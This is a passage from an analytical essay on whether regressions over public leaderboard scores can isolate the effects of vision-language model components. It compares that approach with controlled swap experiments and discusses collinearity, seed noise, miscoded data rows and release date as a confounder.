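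Ruan and colleagues do interpret some of their weights. HumanEval, a programming test, received a large weight in their forecasts of how well models act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They conclude that programming ability is important for agents. The weight shows that programming scores help predict agent scores. Training a model on more code may well make it a better agent, but the weight doesn't show that. They also assume that benchmark questions haven't leaked into training data and that all models in a family turn compute into capability equally well, and they acknowledge that both assumptions could fail. They add that the method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pre-training.

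### Predicting language models from their design

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full leaderboard regression because it predicts scores from many design choices at once. The researchers recorded the architecture and training data of 92 open language models and tried to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Since many developers don't publish their data, the researchers also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt. They used the proportions of web pages, code and other material in these texts as clues to the model's training data.

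Their regression method, XGBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture thresholds and interactions that a linear equation misses. For example, code in the training data might help up to a certain share and hurt beyond it. But trees can't extrapolate beyond the range of the models used to fit them.

For each benchmark, the researchers started with two features, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They then repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the forecasting error most, until further additions made almost no difference. To measure the error, they split the models into three groups and forecast each group's scores from the other two. The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. It fell from 9.51 percentage points to 6.85 on Lambada, a word-prediction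 test, and from 8.08 to 6.93 on HumanEval.

The differences are statistically significant, but the test repeats the analysis 50 times on the same 92 models. This shows that the gain doesn't depend on one lucky split, but not that it would hold for other models. The forecasts may also look better than they would for an entirely new family. The researchers chose features that reduced forecasting error, apparently on the same models they used to report the gain. The paper also doesn't mention keeping families together when splitting the data, and 17 of the 92 models belong to one family, Pythia, so a forecast for one Pythia model could draw on the scores of others.

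Liu and colleagues used Shapley values (SHAP) to find out which features mattered. These values divide the difference between one model's forecast and the average forecast among the model's features. Each feature's share is the average change in the forecast from adding that feature's value, across every possible order of adding the features.

If half the 8-billion-parameter models on the imaginary board use SigLIP, the average forecast for all models of that size is 52, and the forecast for one with SigLIP is 55. A standard SHAP calculation credits the extra 3 points to the encoder under Set A, but under Set B it assigns −1 to the encoder and +4 to the connector. SHAP values accurately describe a fitted equation, but they can't show which of two equally good equations is right.

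Liu and colleagues found that the number of parameters and the amount of training data had a large influence on every benchmark. Models whose training data contained more than about 20% to 25% code did better on HumanEval and worse on several tests of ordinary language, and the researchers suggest 15% to 25% as a compromise. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects.

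Most of the 92 models behind the finding about code came from other developers, but five are small models that the researchers trained themselves, with code shares ranging from zero to 100%.

Liu and colleagues say that their analysis is observational and that causal claims need experiments. Their data include few models above 50 billion parameters. They warn that developers probably release some kinds of models more readily than others, that popular designs change over time, and that the features they use omit details of how developers ran training. Changes over time make the effect of architecture particularly hard to estimate, since newer designs tend to come with newer data.

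The researchers checked for one form of selective reporting, the tendency for noisy estimates to look large. After correction, grouped-query attention, a more efficient way for a model to process its context, was still associated with 3.4 more points, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 6.3. But this estimate accounts only for model size and training tokens, so it could also reflect other improvements in the models that use grouped-query attention. The data also exclude models that developers never released, and no correction can recover their scores.

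### Testing two of the findings by training

Liu and colleagues also tested two of their findings by training new models with 460 million parameters. They kept the architecture and settings the same and varied only the mix of training data. They trained each model on 10 billion tokens, about 10% of a full training run.

In the first experiment, the share of code was 10%, 20%, 25% or 30%. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. On Lambada, loss rose from 3.406 with 10% code to 3.426 with 30%, so more code made the model slightly worse at ordinary language. On HumanEval, loss fell from 1.533 with 10% code to 1.331 with 25%, then stayed the same at 30%. These results agree with the suggested compromise. Data from the public models had also suggested that about 8% code was best for language alone, but the reported results include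 no mix below 10%, so they can't show whether using less would hurt.

The second experiment, on web data, was less conclusive. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.86% with 30% web data to 28.03% with 90%, a difference of about seven questions out of 817. The corresponding loss was lowest at 50% web data, not at 30% as expected. The researchers say the runs largely validated their predictions, which is fair for code. For web data, the direction is plausible, but the difference is too small to be convincing, especially since the published settings list a single random seed. The researchers did not test any of the architectural findings this way.

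### Using forecasts to choose which swaps to run

One reply to the middle view, based on these experiments, is that importance measures can suggest which controlled swaps are worth running, even if they can't establish causes. Liu and colleagues present their results as a source of hypotheses for such tests. Their own tests used little compute. Each model took about six hours on eight processors, so the seven reported mixes used about 14 processor-days. Swaps in full-size vision-language models would need far more.

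Besides using the ranking of features, an analyst can also look for the combination for which equally good equations give the most different forecasts. In the imaginary example, that could be SigLIP with a resampler, for which Sets A and B forecast 55 and 47. Training that one model would do more to distinguish between the two sets than adding another hundred SigLIP models with MLPs.

Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea to decide which existing models to test on which datasets. Starting with 20% of the scores, they repeatedly added the ones their method was least certain about. This reduced forecasting errors faster than choosing scores at random. Nobody appears to have used the approach to choose which vision-language models to train, but the same reasoning applies.

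Low importance is weaker evidence about a component's effect than high importance. If nearly every listed model uses an MLP connector, the connector can't explain much of the variation in scores, and any importance measure will rank it near the bottom, even though replacing it might change the score a great deal.

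## The case that only controlled swaps isolate a component

A leaderboard regression has to correct for every difference between models that could affect the score, including differences that nobody recorded. A controlled swap removes those differences instead. If a researcher trains one model with CLIP and another with SigLIP and keeps everything else the same, then:

difference in score = component effect + difference in run-to-run noise

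In a controlled swap, one team makes both models and reports both scores, so differences in developers' skill, data cleaning and release decisions don't affect the comparison. Noise remains from random choices during training, such as the connector's starting weights and the order of the examples. The researcher can reduce it by repeating each run and averaging the scores.

Swaps therefore need far fewer models. In the earlier example, estimating an encoder difference with a standard error of 1.4 points took 200 public entries, scattered with a standard deviation of 10 points. If repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single pair of models gives the same standard error (√(1² + 1²) = 1.4), and differences in recipe can't bias the result.

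In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) argue that developers often don't justify critical design decisions, which makes it hard to tell which choices improve performance. To address this, they ran extensive experiments on pretrained parts, architecture, data and training methods, which led to Idefics2, a model with 8 billion parameters.

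### Retraining published models under the same conditions

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (Bugliarello et al., 2020) shows what can happen to published differences between models when the differences in their training recipes are removed. It examined five models that extend the language model BERT to images. Their developers had used different datasets, training objectives and settings. The architectures also differed. Some models used one network to process image and text together (single-stream), while others used two networks to process them separately at first (dual-stream).

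Bugliarello and colleagues retrained all five on the same 2.77 million captioned images, with the same objectives and settings. These are the results from one training run of each:

| Task | ViLBERT | LXMERT | VL-BERT | VisualBERT | UNITER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about photos (VQAv2) | 68.7 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO+) | 71.4 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
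| Checking a sentence against two images (NLVR2) | 72.4 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 59.8 | 50.4 | 57.9 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 76.7 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 74.2 |

Four of the five models are within 0.6 points of each other on VQAv2. The researchers conclude that training data and settings account for most of the differences between the published results, but they don't give a percentage. LXMERT is the clearest example. It had the best published question-answering results, probably because it was trained on a lot of data similar to the test and its pretraining included question answering. Without those advantages, it has the lowest VQAv2 score of the five. A regression on the published scores with no term for this kind of data would have attributed LXMERT's lead to its architecture.

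When the researchers pretrained each model ten times, the five models' average scores still differed significantly on every task. The number of streams explained little of this, since ViLBERT differed significantly from the three single-stream models only in finding captions. The embedding layer, which turns words and image regions into vectors, mattered more. It was the only part that differed between the retrained versions of VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. VisualBERT's embedding layer leaves out where each region is in the image, and VisualBERT did worse than the other two at finding described objects. UNITER's developers had named its training objectives as their main contribution, but in this experiment all the models had the same objectives.

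The study also measured how much scores vary when training is repeated. Repeating only the last stage, fine-tuning on a particular task, gave an average standard deviation of 0.3 points over ten runs, and a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. Repeating the pretraining could also move scores by more than a point on several tasks. LXMERT's scores varied most. Its 62.5 for finding captions came from its worst run and was 10 points below its ten-run average, so most of its apparent 14-point deficit against ViLBERT was due to chance.

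LXMERT's results also illustrate the objection that the common recipe used in controlled swaps may suit one design better than another. Its developers had trained it for 20 passes through the data, but the common recipe trained it for only 10. Bugliarello and colleagues suggest that it may need longer training, in which case the recipe partly explains its low scores.

### Swapping the encoder

Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, applied the same logic to models that write answers. They began by reproducing LLaVA v1.5, a widely copied open model with a CLIP encoder, a two-layer MLP connector and the Vicuna backbone. After simplifying its training to a single stage, they changed one choice at a time. To compare encoders, they gave each one images of 224 by 224 pixels and kept it frozen. Three of their 12 benchmarks show the pattern:

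| Encoder | VQAv2 | Reading text (TextVQA) | Locating objects (RefCOCO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet | 68.26 | 12.31 | 43.24 |
| DINOv2 | 66.29 | 12.62 | 28.65 |
| CLIP | 75.32 | 36.61 | 59.88 |
| SigLIP | 76.32 | 40.50 | 57.94 |

Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 lowered scores by 9 points on VQAv2, 24 on TextVQA and 31 on RefCOCO. Differences this large are very unlikely to be noise, and the rest of the recipe didn't change, so it can't have caused them. But the swap doesn't isolate which feature of CLIP is responsible. CLIP and SigLIP were trained with captions, and their training data included sketches, diagrams and other internet images that DINOv2's did not. The researchers say either difference could be the reason.

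The choice between CLIP and SigLIP is much closer. SigLIP did better on seven benchmarks and worse on four, though the SigLIP encoder was larger (400 million parameters versus 307 million). The two tied at 51.47% on VSR, a true-or-false test of spatial relations. A model would score about the same by always giving the more common answer. Most of the 7-billion-parameter models in the study have exactly this score, so VSR was too hard for them, and even a controlled swap could hardly detect an improvement in the encoder on it.

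DINOv2's effect also depends on the component it is paired with, so no single number describes it. By itself, it was the worst of the four vision encoders at locating objects. But when Karamcheti and colleagues combined its vectors with SigLIP's, RefCOCO accuracy rose from 61.38 to 73.86, and TextVQA fell only from 54.87 to 52.18. Combining it with CLIP raised RefCOCO from 65.28 to 71.07 but cut TextVQA from 49.66 to 15.67.

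Scale may matter too. The study includes versions with 7-billion and 13-billion backbones, trained on the same data. Here is what happened when SigLIP replaced CLIP:

| Backbone | Change in TextVQA | Change in RefCOCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | +5.5 | −1.7 |
| 13 billion | −1.6 | −11.7 |

SigLIP may suit smaller backbones, or the 13-billion-parameter SigLIP run may have gone badly. When Karamcheti and colleagues trained the larger models for longer on more data, the RefCOCO gap shrank to 3.7 points, which fits the second explanation slightly better. Repeated runs with different seeds would show which is right, but they fixed the random starting point and the order of the data, so their significance tests don't cover variation between seeds.

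*MM1* (2024), which also changed one thing at a time, found that image resolution had the largest effect of the encoder choices, followed by the encoder's size and training data. This complicates comparisons between named encoders because public versions of CLIP and SigLIP often take images of different sizes. Swapping one for the other can therefore change the resolution and the number of vectors as well as the type of encoder.

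### Whether encoder rankings hold across language models

If an encoder's effect depends on the language model backbone it is paired with, a ranking made with one backbone may be useless for another. The best evidence on this comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They paired 70 encoders, counting different resolutions of one encoder separately, with each of three small language models to make 210 vision-language models. Every model has a frozen encoder and a two-layer MLP connector. They trained the connector alone on 558,000 examples, then the connector and backbone together on 665,000. Each model's final score is its mean over 11 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 questions from each.

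A different encoder came first with each language model. These are some of the 70, with the winners in bold:

| Encoder (image size in pixels) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP2 So400m/16 (512) | **55.0** | 52.5 | 42.4 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-G/16 (384) | 54.3 | **54.6** | 43.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-G/14 (378) | 52.6 | 47.1 | **45.9** |
| SigLIP2 So400m/14 (384) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 45.6 |
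| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 (384) | 53.0 | 52.6 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 (512) | 54.5 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (224) | 49.8 | 47.8 | 40.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 43.1 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

Encoders rank similarly across the three language models, although Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that no encoder is best for every one. Spearman's correlation between the rankings for any two language models, calculated from the paper's full table, is between 0.86 and 0.89. Six encoders, all versions of SigLIP2, are in the top ten for all three. One of them, So400m/14 at 384 pixels, scores within about half a point of the best encoder for each language model, so a builder could choose it without knowing which of the three it would be used with.

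The pool includes some very weak encoders that do badly with every backbone, which makes high correlations between rankings easy to get. Among the 20 best encoders for Qwen2.5, the correlation between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 rankings falls to about 0.60, and between the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 rankings to about 0.43. A ranking from one backbone is therefore good for making a shortlist but much less reliable for choosing an encoder from it.

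The direction of a swap's effect is also more stable across language models than its size. At 224 pixels, replacing CLIP ViT-L/14 with SigLIP2 So400m/14 adds 1.3 points with Qwen3, 2.3 with SmolLM2 and a little over 3 with Qwen2.5. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 ViT-L/14 lowers the score by 3.0 points with SmolLM2 but by 11.6 with Qwen3. Sometimes the direction changes too, as when SigLIP2 ViT-G/16 scores 7.5 points higher than MetaCLIP 2 ViT-G/14 with Qwen3 but about 3 lower with SmolLM2.

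Defenders of controlled swaps can reply that this is a reason to run more of them. The experiment is a crossed design, meaning that it includes every combination of encoder and language model, and such a design can measure how much the effects depend on the partner. The analyst writes each score as:

score = overall mean + encoder effect + language-model effect + remainder

An encoder's effect is the difference between its average score over the three language models and the overall mean. A language model's effect is defined the same way, and the remainder is the part of each score that the mean and the two effects don't explain. If each encoder's effect were the same with every language model, the remainder would contain only noise. In Yang and colleagues' table, encoder effects account for about 71% of the variation in the 210 scores, language-model effects for about 22%, and the remainder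 for 7% or 8%. The remainder has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, against 5.8 for the encoder averages. Adding the two effects to the mean therefore predicts the scores of most combinations well, but an error of 2.3 points is enough to reorder the leading encoders.

The remainder mixes real dependence on the partner with noise from individual runs, and the table can't separate them because it has only one score for each combination. For example, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 at 512 pixels was third of the 70 encoders with Qwen2.5, but with Qwen3 it scored 13 points less than the same encoder at 384 pixels. Its TextVQA score with Qwen3 was 12, compared with 45 for the 384-pixel version. A failed training run seems more likely than a real incompatibility, although the 512-pixel encoder also did badly with SmolLM2. Five encoders, including this one, account for nearly 40% of the remainder. Retraining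 the 15 models that use them would take little compute compared with training the original 210, and would show how much of the apparent interaction is real.

### Swapping the backbone

Averaged over the same 70 encoders, Yang and colleagues' models score 44.2 with Qwen2.5, 41.4 with Qwen3 and 36.5 with SmolLM2. The three language models are almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain the 7.7-point gap between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2. Averaging also removes most of the noise from individual runs, leaving a standard error of about 0.4 points on that gap if the encoders are treated as independent.

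It is more surprising that Qwen3 does worse than Qwen2.5, which is older and slightly smaller. Qwen3 may be a poorer starting point for a vision-language model of this size. But the learning rates, amount of data and limit of 128 new tokens per answer were the same for all three, and another recipe might suit Qwen3 better. Which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to know which backbone is better in general, but not to someone who plans to use this recipe.

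Karamcheti and colleagues found smaller effects. Replacing Vicuna with Llama-2, the model from which Vicuna was made, produced no significant difference overall. Neither did replacing Llama-2 with Mistral, although Mistral is better on text-only benchmarks. The p-value for Mistral was 0.031, above the study's threshold of 0.01. That result doesn't show that Llama-2 and Mistral are equivalent. Mistral raised RefCOCO accuracy from 65.24 to 71.10, while TextVQA accuracy fell slightly, from 44.92 to 44.40, so an average over benchmarks hides a gain that could matter to someone who needs to locate objects.

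A backbone swap also can't keep everything else the same. Karamcheti and colleagues had to phrase prompts differently for Vicuna, which uses a conversational format, and for Llama-2, which doesn't. Li and colleagues' experiment with 34 backbones shares this limitation.

### Swapping the connector

Connector swaps are especially hard to interpret because a linear map or an MLP passes on all the encoder's vectors, while a resampler does not. A swap between the two types therefore changes both how the vectors are converted and how much visual information reaches the backbone.

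*To Preserve or To Compress* (2024) compares the two types at several resolutions. Raising the image size from 224 to 336 pixels gave these improvements:

| Type of task | Connectors that keep all vectors | Connectors that compress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-grained perception | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Coarse-grained perception | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Reasoning | 2.3% | 4.3% |

The compressing connectors gained more on all three when the resolution rose from 224 to 336 pixels, so a swap between the types would give a different result at each resolution. Going up to 448 pixels added little for either type. The paper attributes this to diminishing returns and a lack of training data for higher resolutions, which would make it another effect of the recipe. When the paper compares compressing connectors at 448 pixels, it fixes the output at 144 vectors, which separates the effect of the compression method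 from that of the amount of compression.

*InfiMM-HD* (2024), which describes a model for images of up to 1344 by 1344 pixels, reports what looks like the opposite result. There, a resampler limited the gain from higher resolution. The two findings may be compatible, because compression may discard little of value at low resolution, whereas a large page of small print contains more detail than a fixed number of vectors can hold. But the studies also differ in data and training, and neither tests both types of connector across the full range of resolutions. For now, controlled experiments support the claim that connector effects depend on resolution better than they support any general ranking of connectors.

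### Recipes, scale and cost

Choices about training can affect scores as much as components do. In Karamcheti and colleagues' experiments, training for two passes through the data instead of one raised RefCOCO accuracy from 64.08 to 71.23, about as much as replacing Vicuna with Mistral did (to 71.10). If Mistral leads only because it learns the required answer format sooner, its lead might shrink after a second pass. Training the encoder along with the rest of the model, instead of freezing it, cut RefCOCO accuracy to 42.56. Other developers train the encoder successfully, and an encoder that looks weak when frozen might catch up under their recipes.

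Many of the published encoder comparisons are also variations on one recipe. Karamcheti and colleagues started from LLaVA v1.5, and Yang and colleagues used its training data and stages. Tong, Brown and colleagues built on LLaVA's code for *Cambrian-1* (2024), which also compares encoders under a common recipe. Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues did the same for *LLaVA-MORE* (2025), which compares both encoders and language models. If these studies agree that encoders trained on captions do best, that could be partly because the LLaVA recipe favours them. Leaderboard data has the advantage of covering a wider variety of recipes.

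Most swaps also use small models. Yang and colleagues' backbones have less than 2 billion parameters, and Karamcheti and colleagues say it remains an open question how far their findings generalise to models with 70 billion parameters or more. Too small a backbone could hide an encoder's advantage entirely. *MM1* used a backbone of 2.9 billion parameters for its encoder tests, rather than the 1.2 billion of its other experiments, to make sure the language model had enough capacity to use the larger encoders.

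These objections show that one swap measures a component's effect for only one recipe, one scale and one set of other components. They don't make leaderboard coefficients more trustworthy, because a coefficient also depends on the recipes and sizes in the data and can also be biased by omitted variables. Researchers can find out how far a swap's result extends by treating the recipe as another factor in a crossed design, for example by testing two encoders both frozen and trained, after one training pass and after two.

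The main obstacle to controlled swaps is compute, but they can take less than the largest experiments have used. Karamcheti and colleagues can train a 7-billion-parameter model in under nine hours on eight GPUs, or at most 3 GPU-days. Crossing three encoders, four connectors and three backbones gives 36 combinations, or 108 runs with three seeds each. Those runs would take roughly 320 GPU-days if every combination takes about as long to train. Bugliarello and colleagues used 1,500 GPU-days to study much smaller models, largely because they repeated so many runs.

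A team may also be able to discard weak candidates before training anything. Yang and colleagues mainly set out to test RAVEL, a measure that checks whether images an encoder treats as similar have captions that the language model also treats as similar. RAVEL doesn't require training the combined model, and its ranking of the 70 encoders correlated with their actual scores at between 0.82 and 0.90. A team could use it to choose a shortlist of encoders and use the saved computing time for repeated seeds or a larger backbone. But RAVEL has not been shown to separate the leading encoders from each other, so the team would still have to run the swaps for those.

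## Whether components that come bundled together can be separated

In a controlled swap, the researcher decides which encoder goes with which connector and backbone. On a leaderboard, developers have already made those choices, and many chose similarly. A team that adopts a newer encoder often adopts a newer backbone and more training data in the same release, then publishes the model in several sizes. A regression can separate the effects of these components only if enough entries combine them differently.

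### How collinearity widens the standard error

Suppose that eight models share a backbone and a training dataset:

| Model | Encoder | Connector | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | SigLIP | MLP | 60 |
| B | SigLIP | MLP | 62 |
| C | SigLIP | MLP | 58 |
| D | SigLIP | MLP | 60 |
| E | CLIP | MLP | 57 |
| F | CLIP | Resampler | 53 |
| G | CLIP | Resampler | 55 |
| H | CLIP | Resampler | 54 |

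The SigLIP models average 60 and the three models with a resampler average 54, so the encoder and connector together account for 6 points. How the regression divides those points depends only on model E's score. Because E scores 57, the regression attributes 3 points to SigLIP (60 − 57) and 3 to the MLP (57 − 54). If a lucky training run had raised E's score to 61, the coefficients would have been −1 for SigLIP and +7 for the MLP.

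The variance inflation factor measures how much precision the overlap costs. To calculate it for the encoder, the analyst ignores the scores, regresses the encoder indicator on the other components, and notes the R-squared:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R-squared)

The variance inflation factor is the ratio of the coefficient's variance to what it would be if the components were unrelated, so the standard error is multiplied by the factor's square root. For the eight models, R-squared is 0.6, so the factor is 2.5 and the standard error is 1.6 times as large.

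In the earlier example of 200 independent entries, half with CLIP and half with SigLIP, the standard error was 1.4 points. Suppose 95 of the 100 SigLIP models have an MLP and 95 of the 100 CLIP models have a resampler. The R-squared between encoder and connector is then 0.81, so the variance inflation factor is 5.3 and the standard error grows 2.3 times, to 3.2 points. A real gap of 4 points would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero.

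Adding ten entries that break the usual pattern, five of each kind, would reduce the standard error from 3.2 to about 2.4, while adding ten that follow the pattern would leave it at 3.2. If no entry broke the pattern, R-squared would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. The two effects could not be estimated separately, as with Sets A and B earlier, and statistical software would typically drop one of the components or report an error.

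A low factor doesn't make a coefficient trustworthy. The calculation uses only the recorded components, so it can't detect an omitted variable.

### A grid that crosses two sizes

The nine results in *TALENT* show what an analyst gains when components vary independently. Each row is a size of vision-language model, each column is a size of the separate language model, and the figures are percentages of table questions answered correctly:

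| Vision-language model | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 74.73 | 81.13 | 83.73 |
| 7 billion | 76.53 | 80.67 | 83.25 |
| 32 billion | 79.60 | 81.95 | 83.80 |

Every size of the vision-language model appears with every size of the language model, so the variance inflation factor is 1, and dropping either size from the equation leaves the other's coefficient unchanged. Refitting the equation with natural logarithms reproduces the published coefficients, 0.84 for vision-language model size and 2.66 for language model size.

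If the researchers had instead always matched the sizes, as a developer releasing small, medium and large versions might, they would have only the three results on the diagonal. A regression on those three gives a combined coefficient of 3.6, close to the full grid's total of 3.5, but it can't show how much of that comes from each component.

One extra result makes it possible to separate the effects of the two components, but not reliably. Adding the pairing of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 3-billion-parameter language model gives coefficients of 0.8 for the vision-language model and 2.8 for the language model, close to the full grid's. Adding the reverse pairing instead gives −2.6 and 6.2, which implies that a larger vision-language model lowers the score. Both results are genuine, and an analyst who had only one of them could not tell whether it was misleading.

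The grid also shows an interaction that would not be visible if the two models were always the same size. Enlarging the vision-language model from 3 to 32 billion parameters adds 4.9 points when the language model has 3 billion, but only 0.1 when it has 32 billion. The coefficient of 0.84 averages over these cases.

### Encoders and families in a list of 115 models

Zhao and colleagues publish the encoder, backbone size and family that they recorded for each of their 115 models, including the seven they added later. Counting the labels shows how far encoders and families overlap:

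| Family label | Entries | Encoder labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prismatic | 63 | CLIP (33), SigLIP (13), SigLIP with DINOv2 (13), CLIP with DINOv2 (2), DINOv2 (1), ViT (1) |
| BLIP | 9 | ViT |
| Qwen | 8 | ViT (6), CLIP (2) |
| LLaVA | 6 | CLIP |
| OpenFlamingo | 5 | NFNet |
| InternLM | 5 | CLIP |
| Cambrian | 4 | The same four encoders in every model |
| MiniGPT4 | 4 | ViT |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 3 | CLIP |
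| GPT-4 and Gemini | 6 | Unknown |
| mPLUG-Owl | 1 | ViT |
| Fuyu | 1 | None |

If an ordinary regression on these models includes an indicator for each family, the indicators absorb whatever a family's models have in common, so encoder effects can be estimated only from families that use more than one encoder. NFNet and OpenFlamingo always occur together, so their effects can't be separated. The LLaVA models can't be used to separate CLIP's effect from the effects of LLaVA's data or training, and the same is true of the BLIP models and their encoder.

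Among the original 108 models, only the Prismatic family has more than one encoder label. Karamcheti and colleagues trained most of the Prismatic models for their controlled experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained the other 15, which pair each of five backbones with the same three encoders. A regression that includes family would therefore estimate encoder effects mainly from controlled swaps, even though most of the other families are ordinary public releases. The 45 models outside Prismatic would help estimate the effect of backbone size but add no direct evidence about encoders.

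The regression would also be a poor way to analyse those swaps. The 33 Prismatic models with CLIP differ in backbone, dataset and number of training passes. In two of them, Karamcheti and colleagues also trained the encoder, which sharply reduced accuracy at locating objects. No SigLIP model in the list was trained this way, so the reduction lowers only CLIP's average. Comparing matched pairs would avoid the problem.

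The label "ViT" (vision transformer) is also misleading, because most CLIP and SigLIP encoders are vision transformers too. In this list it covers the encoders in BLIP and Qwen-VL, as well as a Prismatic encoder trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. If the regression includes model family as a variable, the ViT coefficient for the original models depends entirely on that Prismatic encoder, and a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of the effect of BLIP's encoders.

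### What a miscoded row does

The two exceptions in the Qwen family are DeepSeek-VL2-tiny and DeepSeek-VL2-small, which Zhao and colleagues list under Qwen with a CLIP encoder. But the models' developers, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), report in *DeepSeek-VL2* that the models use a single SigLIP encoder and DeepSeek's own language models. Both the Qwen and CLIP labels are therefore wrong, and the apparent comparison between ViT and CLIP within the Qwen family isn't real.

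The damage is easy to calculate. With family indicators, the ViT coefficient is a weighted average of the differences between ViT and CLIP within each family. The weight for a family is:

number with ViT × number with CLIP / total number with either

For Prismatic, this is 1 × 33 / 34 = 0.97. With one miscoded DeepSeek model alongside the six Qwen models, the Qwen family has a weight of 6 × 1 / 7 = 0.86, or 47% of the total. With both, its weight is 1.5, or 61%. (These figures treat each combination of encoders as a separate type and ignore backbone size.)

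Suppose the ImageNet classifier scores 10 points below CLIP in Prismatic, and the Qwen models score 5 points above the DeepSeek models. With the correct labels, the classifier's coefficient is −10. With one row miscoded it is about −3, and with two it is about −1.

The analyst would not notice the two coding errors from the standard error, because they make the ViT coefficient look more precise. Predicting the ViT label from family alone gives a variance inflation factor of about 17 with correct coding, but about 7 with the two errors.

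An encoder label that is wrong for a whole model family can do less harm than one that is wrong for only some of its models. The list gives NFNet as the encoder for all five OpenFlamingo models, although their file names contain "vitl", which suggests a large vision transformer. If the label is wrong, correcting it for all five would leave the other encoder coefficients unchanged in a regression that includes family indicators, because the OpenFlamingo indicator absorbs the label either way. Without family indicators, the correction could change those coefficients considerably. An analyst should therefore first check the rows that make a family appear to use more than one encoder.

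The sizes in the DeepSeek rows are also doubtful. The list gives backbones of 10 and 28 billion parameters, probably 1.0 and 2.8 billion with the decimal points missing. Wu and colleagues report 1.0 and 2.8 billion as activated parameters, the ones the model uses for each word-piece. The models have a mixture-of-experts design, which stores many specialised subnetworks but runs only a few at a time. The small version's backbone stores 16 billion parameters and activates 2.4 billion, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If each doubling adds 3 points, the choice between the stored and activated counts changes the model's expected score by about 8 points.

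These errors probably matter less for Zhao and colleagues' forecasts than for anyone who reads the encoder terms as effects.

### How current families pair encoders with backbones

The 26 models in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* come from two QwenVL and three InternVL series, with backbones of roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that larger models within a series often have a different encoder and connector too, which their backbone-only count leaves out. For each series and benchmark, they fit:

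error = floor + A / (backbone size)^α + B / (number of visual vectors)^β

The floor is the error that would remain with an unlimited backbone and unlimited visual detail. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as each quantity grows. Fitting each series separately removes stable differences between series, much as family indicators would. The predictions fit the observed errors closely, with an R-squared of 0.898.

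The evidence for β is much cleaner than that for α. The researchers changed the number of visual vectors by resizing the images and left the model unchanged, so the encoder and training can't account for the difference. They could change the backbone only by moving to another model in the series, which may also have a different encoder. If it does, the fitted α measures the two changes together. The study has 650 measurements, but only four to six backbone sizes in each series.

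Suppose, for example, that the four smaller InternVL2.5 models in the study (1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters) share one encoder, and the two larger ones (26 and 38 billion) share a bigger one. Predicting the encoder from the logarithm of model size then gives an R-squared of 0.76 and a variance inflation factor of about 4, which would double the standard errors. The estimated split between encoder and backbone effects would also depend heavily on whether the effect of size is in fact logarithmic.

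Among the fits that gave a usable estimate, the typical α was 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for QwenVL. Doubling the backbone would thus remove about 12% of the reducible backbone error in InternVL and 34% in QwenVL. The paper describes the two families as agreeing on α, which is fair mainly by comparison with β, where they differ more than tenfold. Some of the gap in α could come from other changes each developer makes alongside the backbone.

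The difference in β between QwenVL and InternVL reflects another bundled design choice. As images get larger, QwenVL passes many more vectors to its backbone, while InternVL passes only slightly more. An analyst who records only the encoder's name would miss this difference, and the coefficient on the family indicator would include part of its effect.

### Release date as a shared cause

Newer models tend to have newer encoders, newer backbones and better data because all of these improve over time. Release date therefore affects both several of the variables in the regression and many factors that aren't recorded. Suppose that better data and training raise scores by 6 points a year, and that SigLIP entries are on average eight months newer than CLIP entries. If no variable in the regression captures this progress, the omission adds 4 points to the SigLIP coefficient.

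DeepSeek changed several components at once between the first and second generations of its vision-language models. The first model combined SigLIP with a second encoder and handled images at two fixed resolutions. For the second version, Wu and colleagues used SigLIP alone and cut large images into up to nine tiles, each processed separately. They also adopted a mixture-of-experts backbone and expanded and cleaned the training data. The newer models perform better, but comparing the two generations can't show how much each change contributed.

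Adding release date to the regression helps if old and new encoders were in use at the same time, because the comparison then comes mainly from models of similar age. If nearly everyone switched within a few months, date and encoder are collinear, and the encoder's standard error grows. No model released before SigLIP could have used it, so those entries provide no direct evidence of how SigLIP would have performed with older recipes.

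Release date is only a proxy for the improvements that models gained over time. Two models released in the same month may have backbones a year apart in age, or very different training data. I would include release date in any leaderboard regression, but even after adjusting for it, a component's coefficient could still reflect the developer's resources.

### Why entries from one family carry less information

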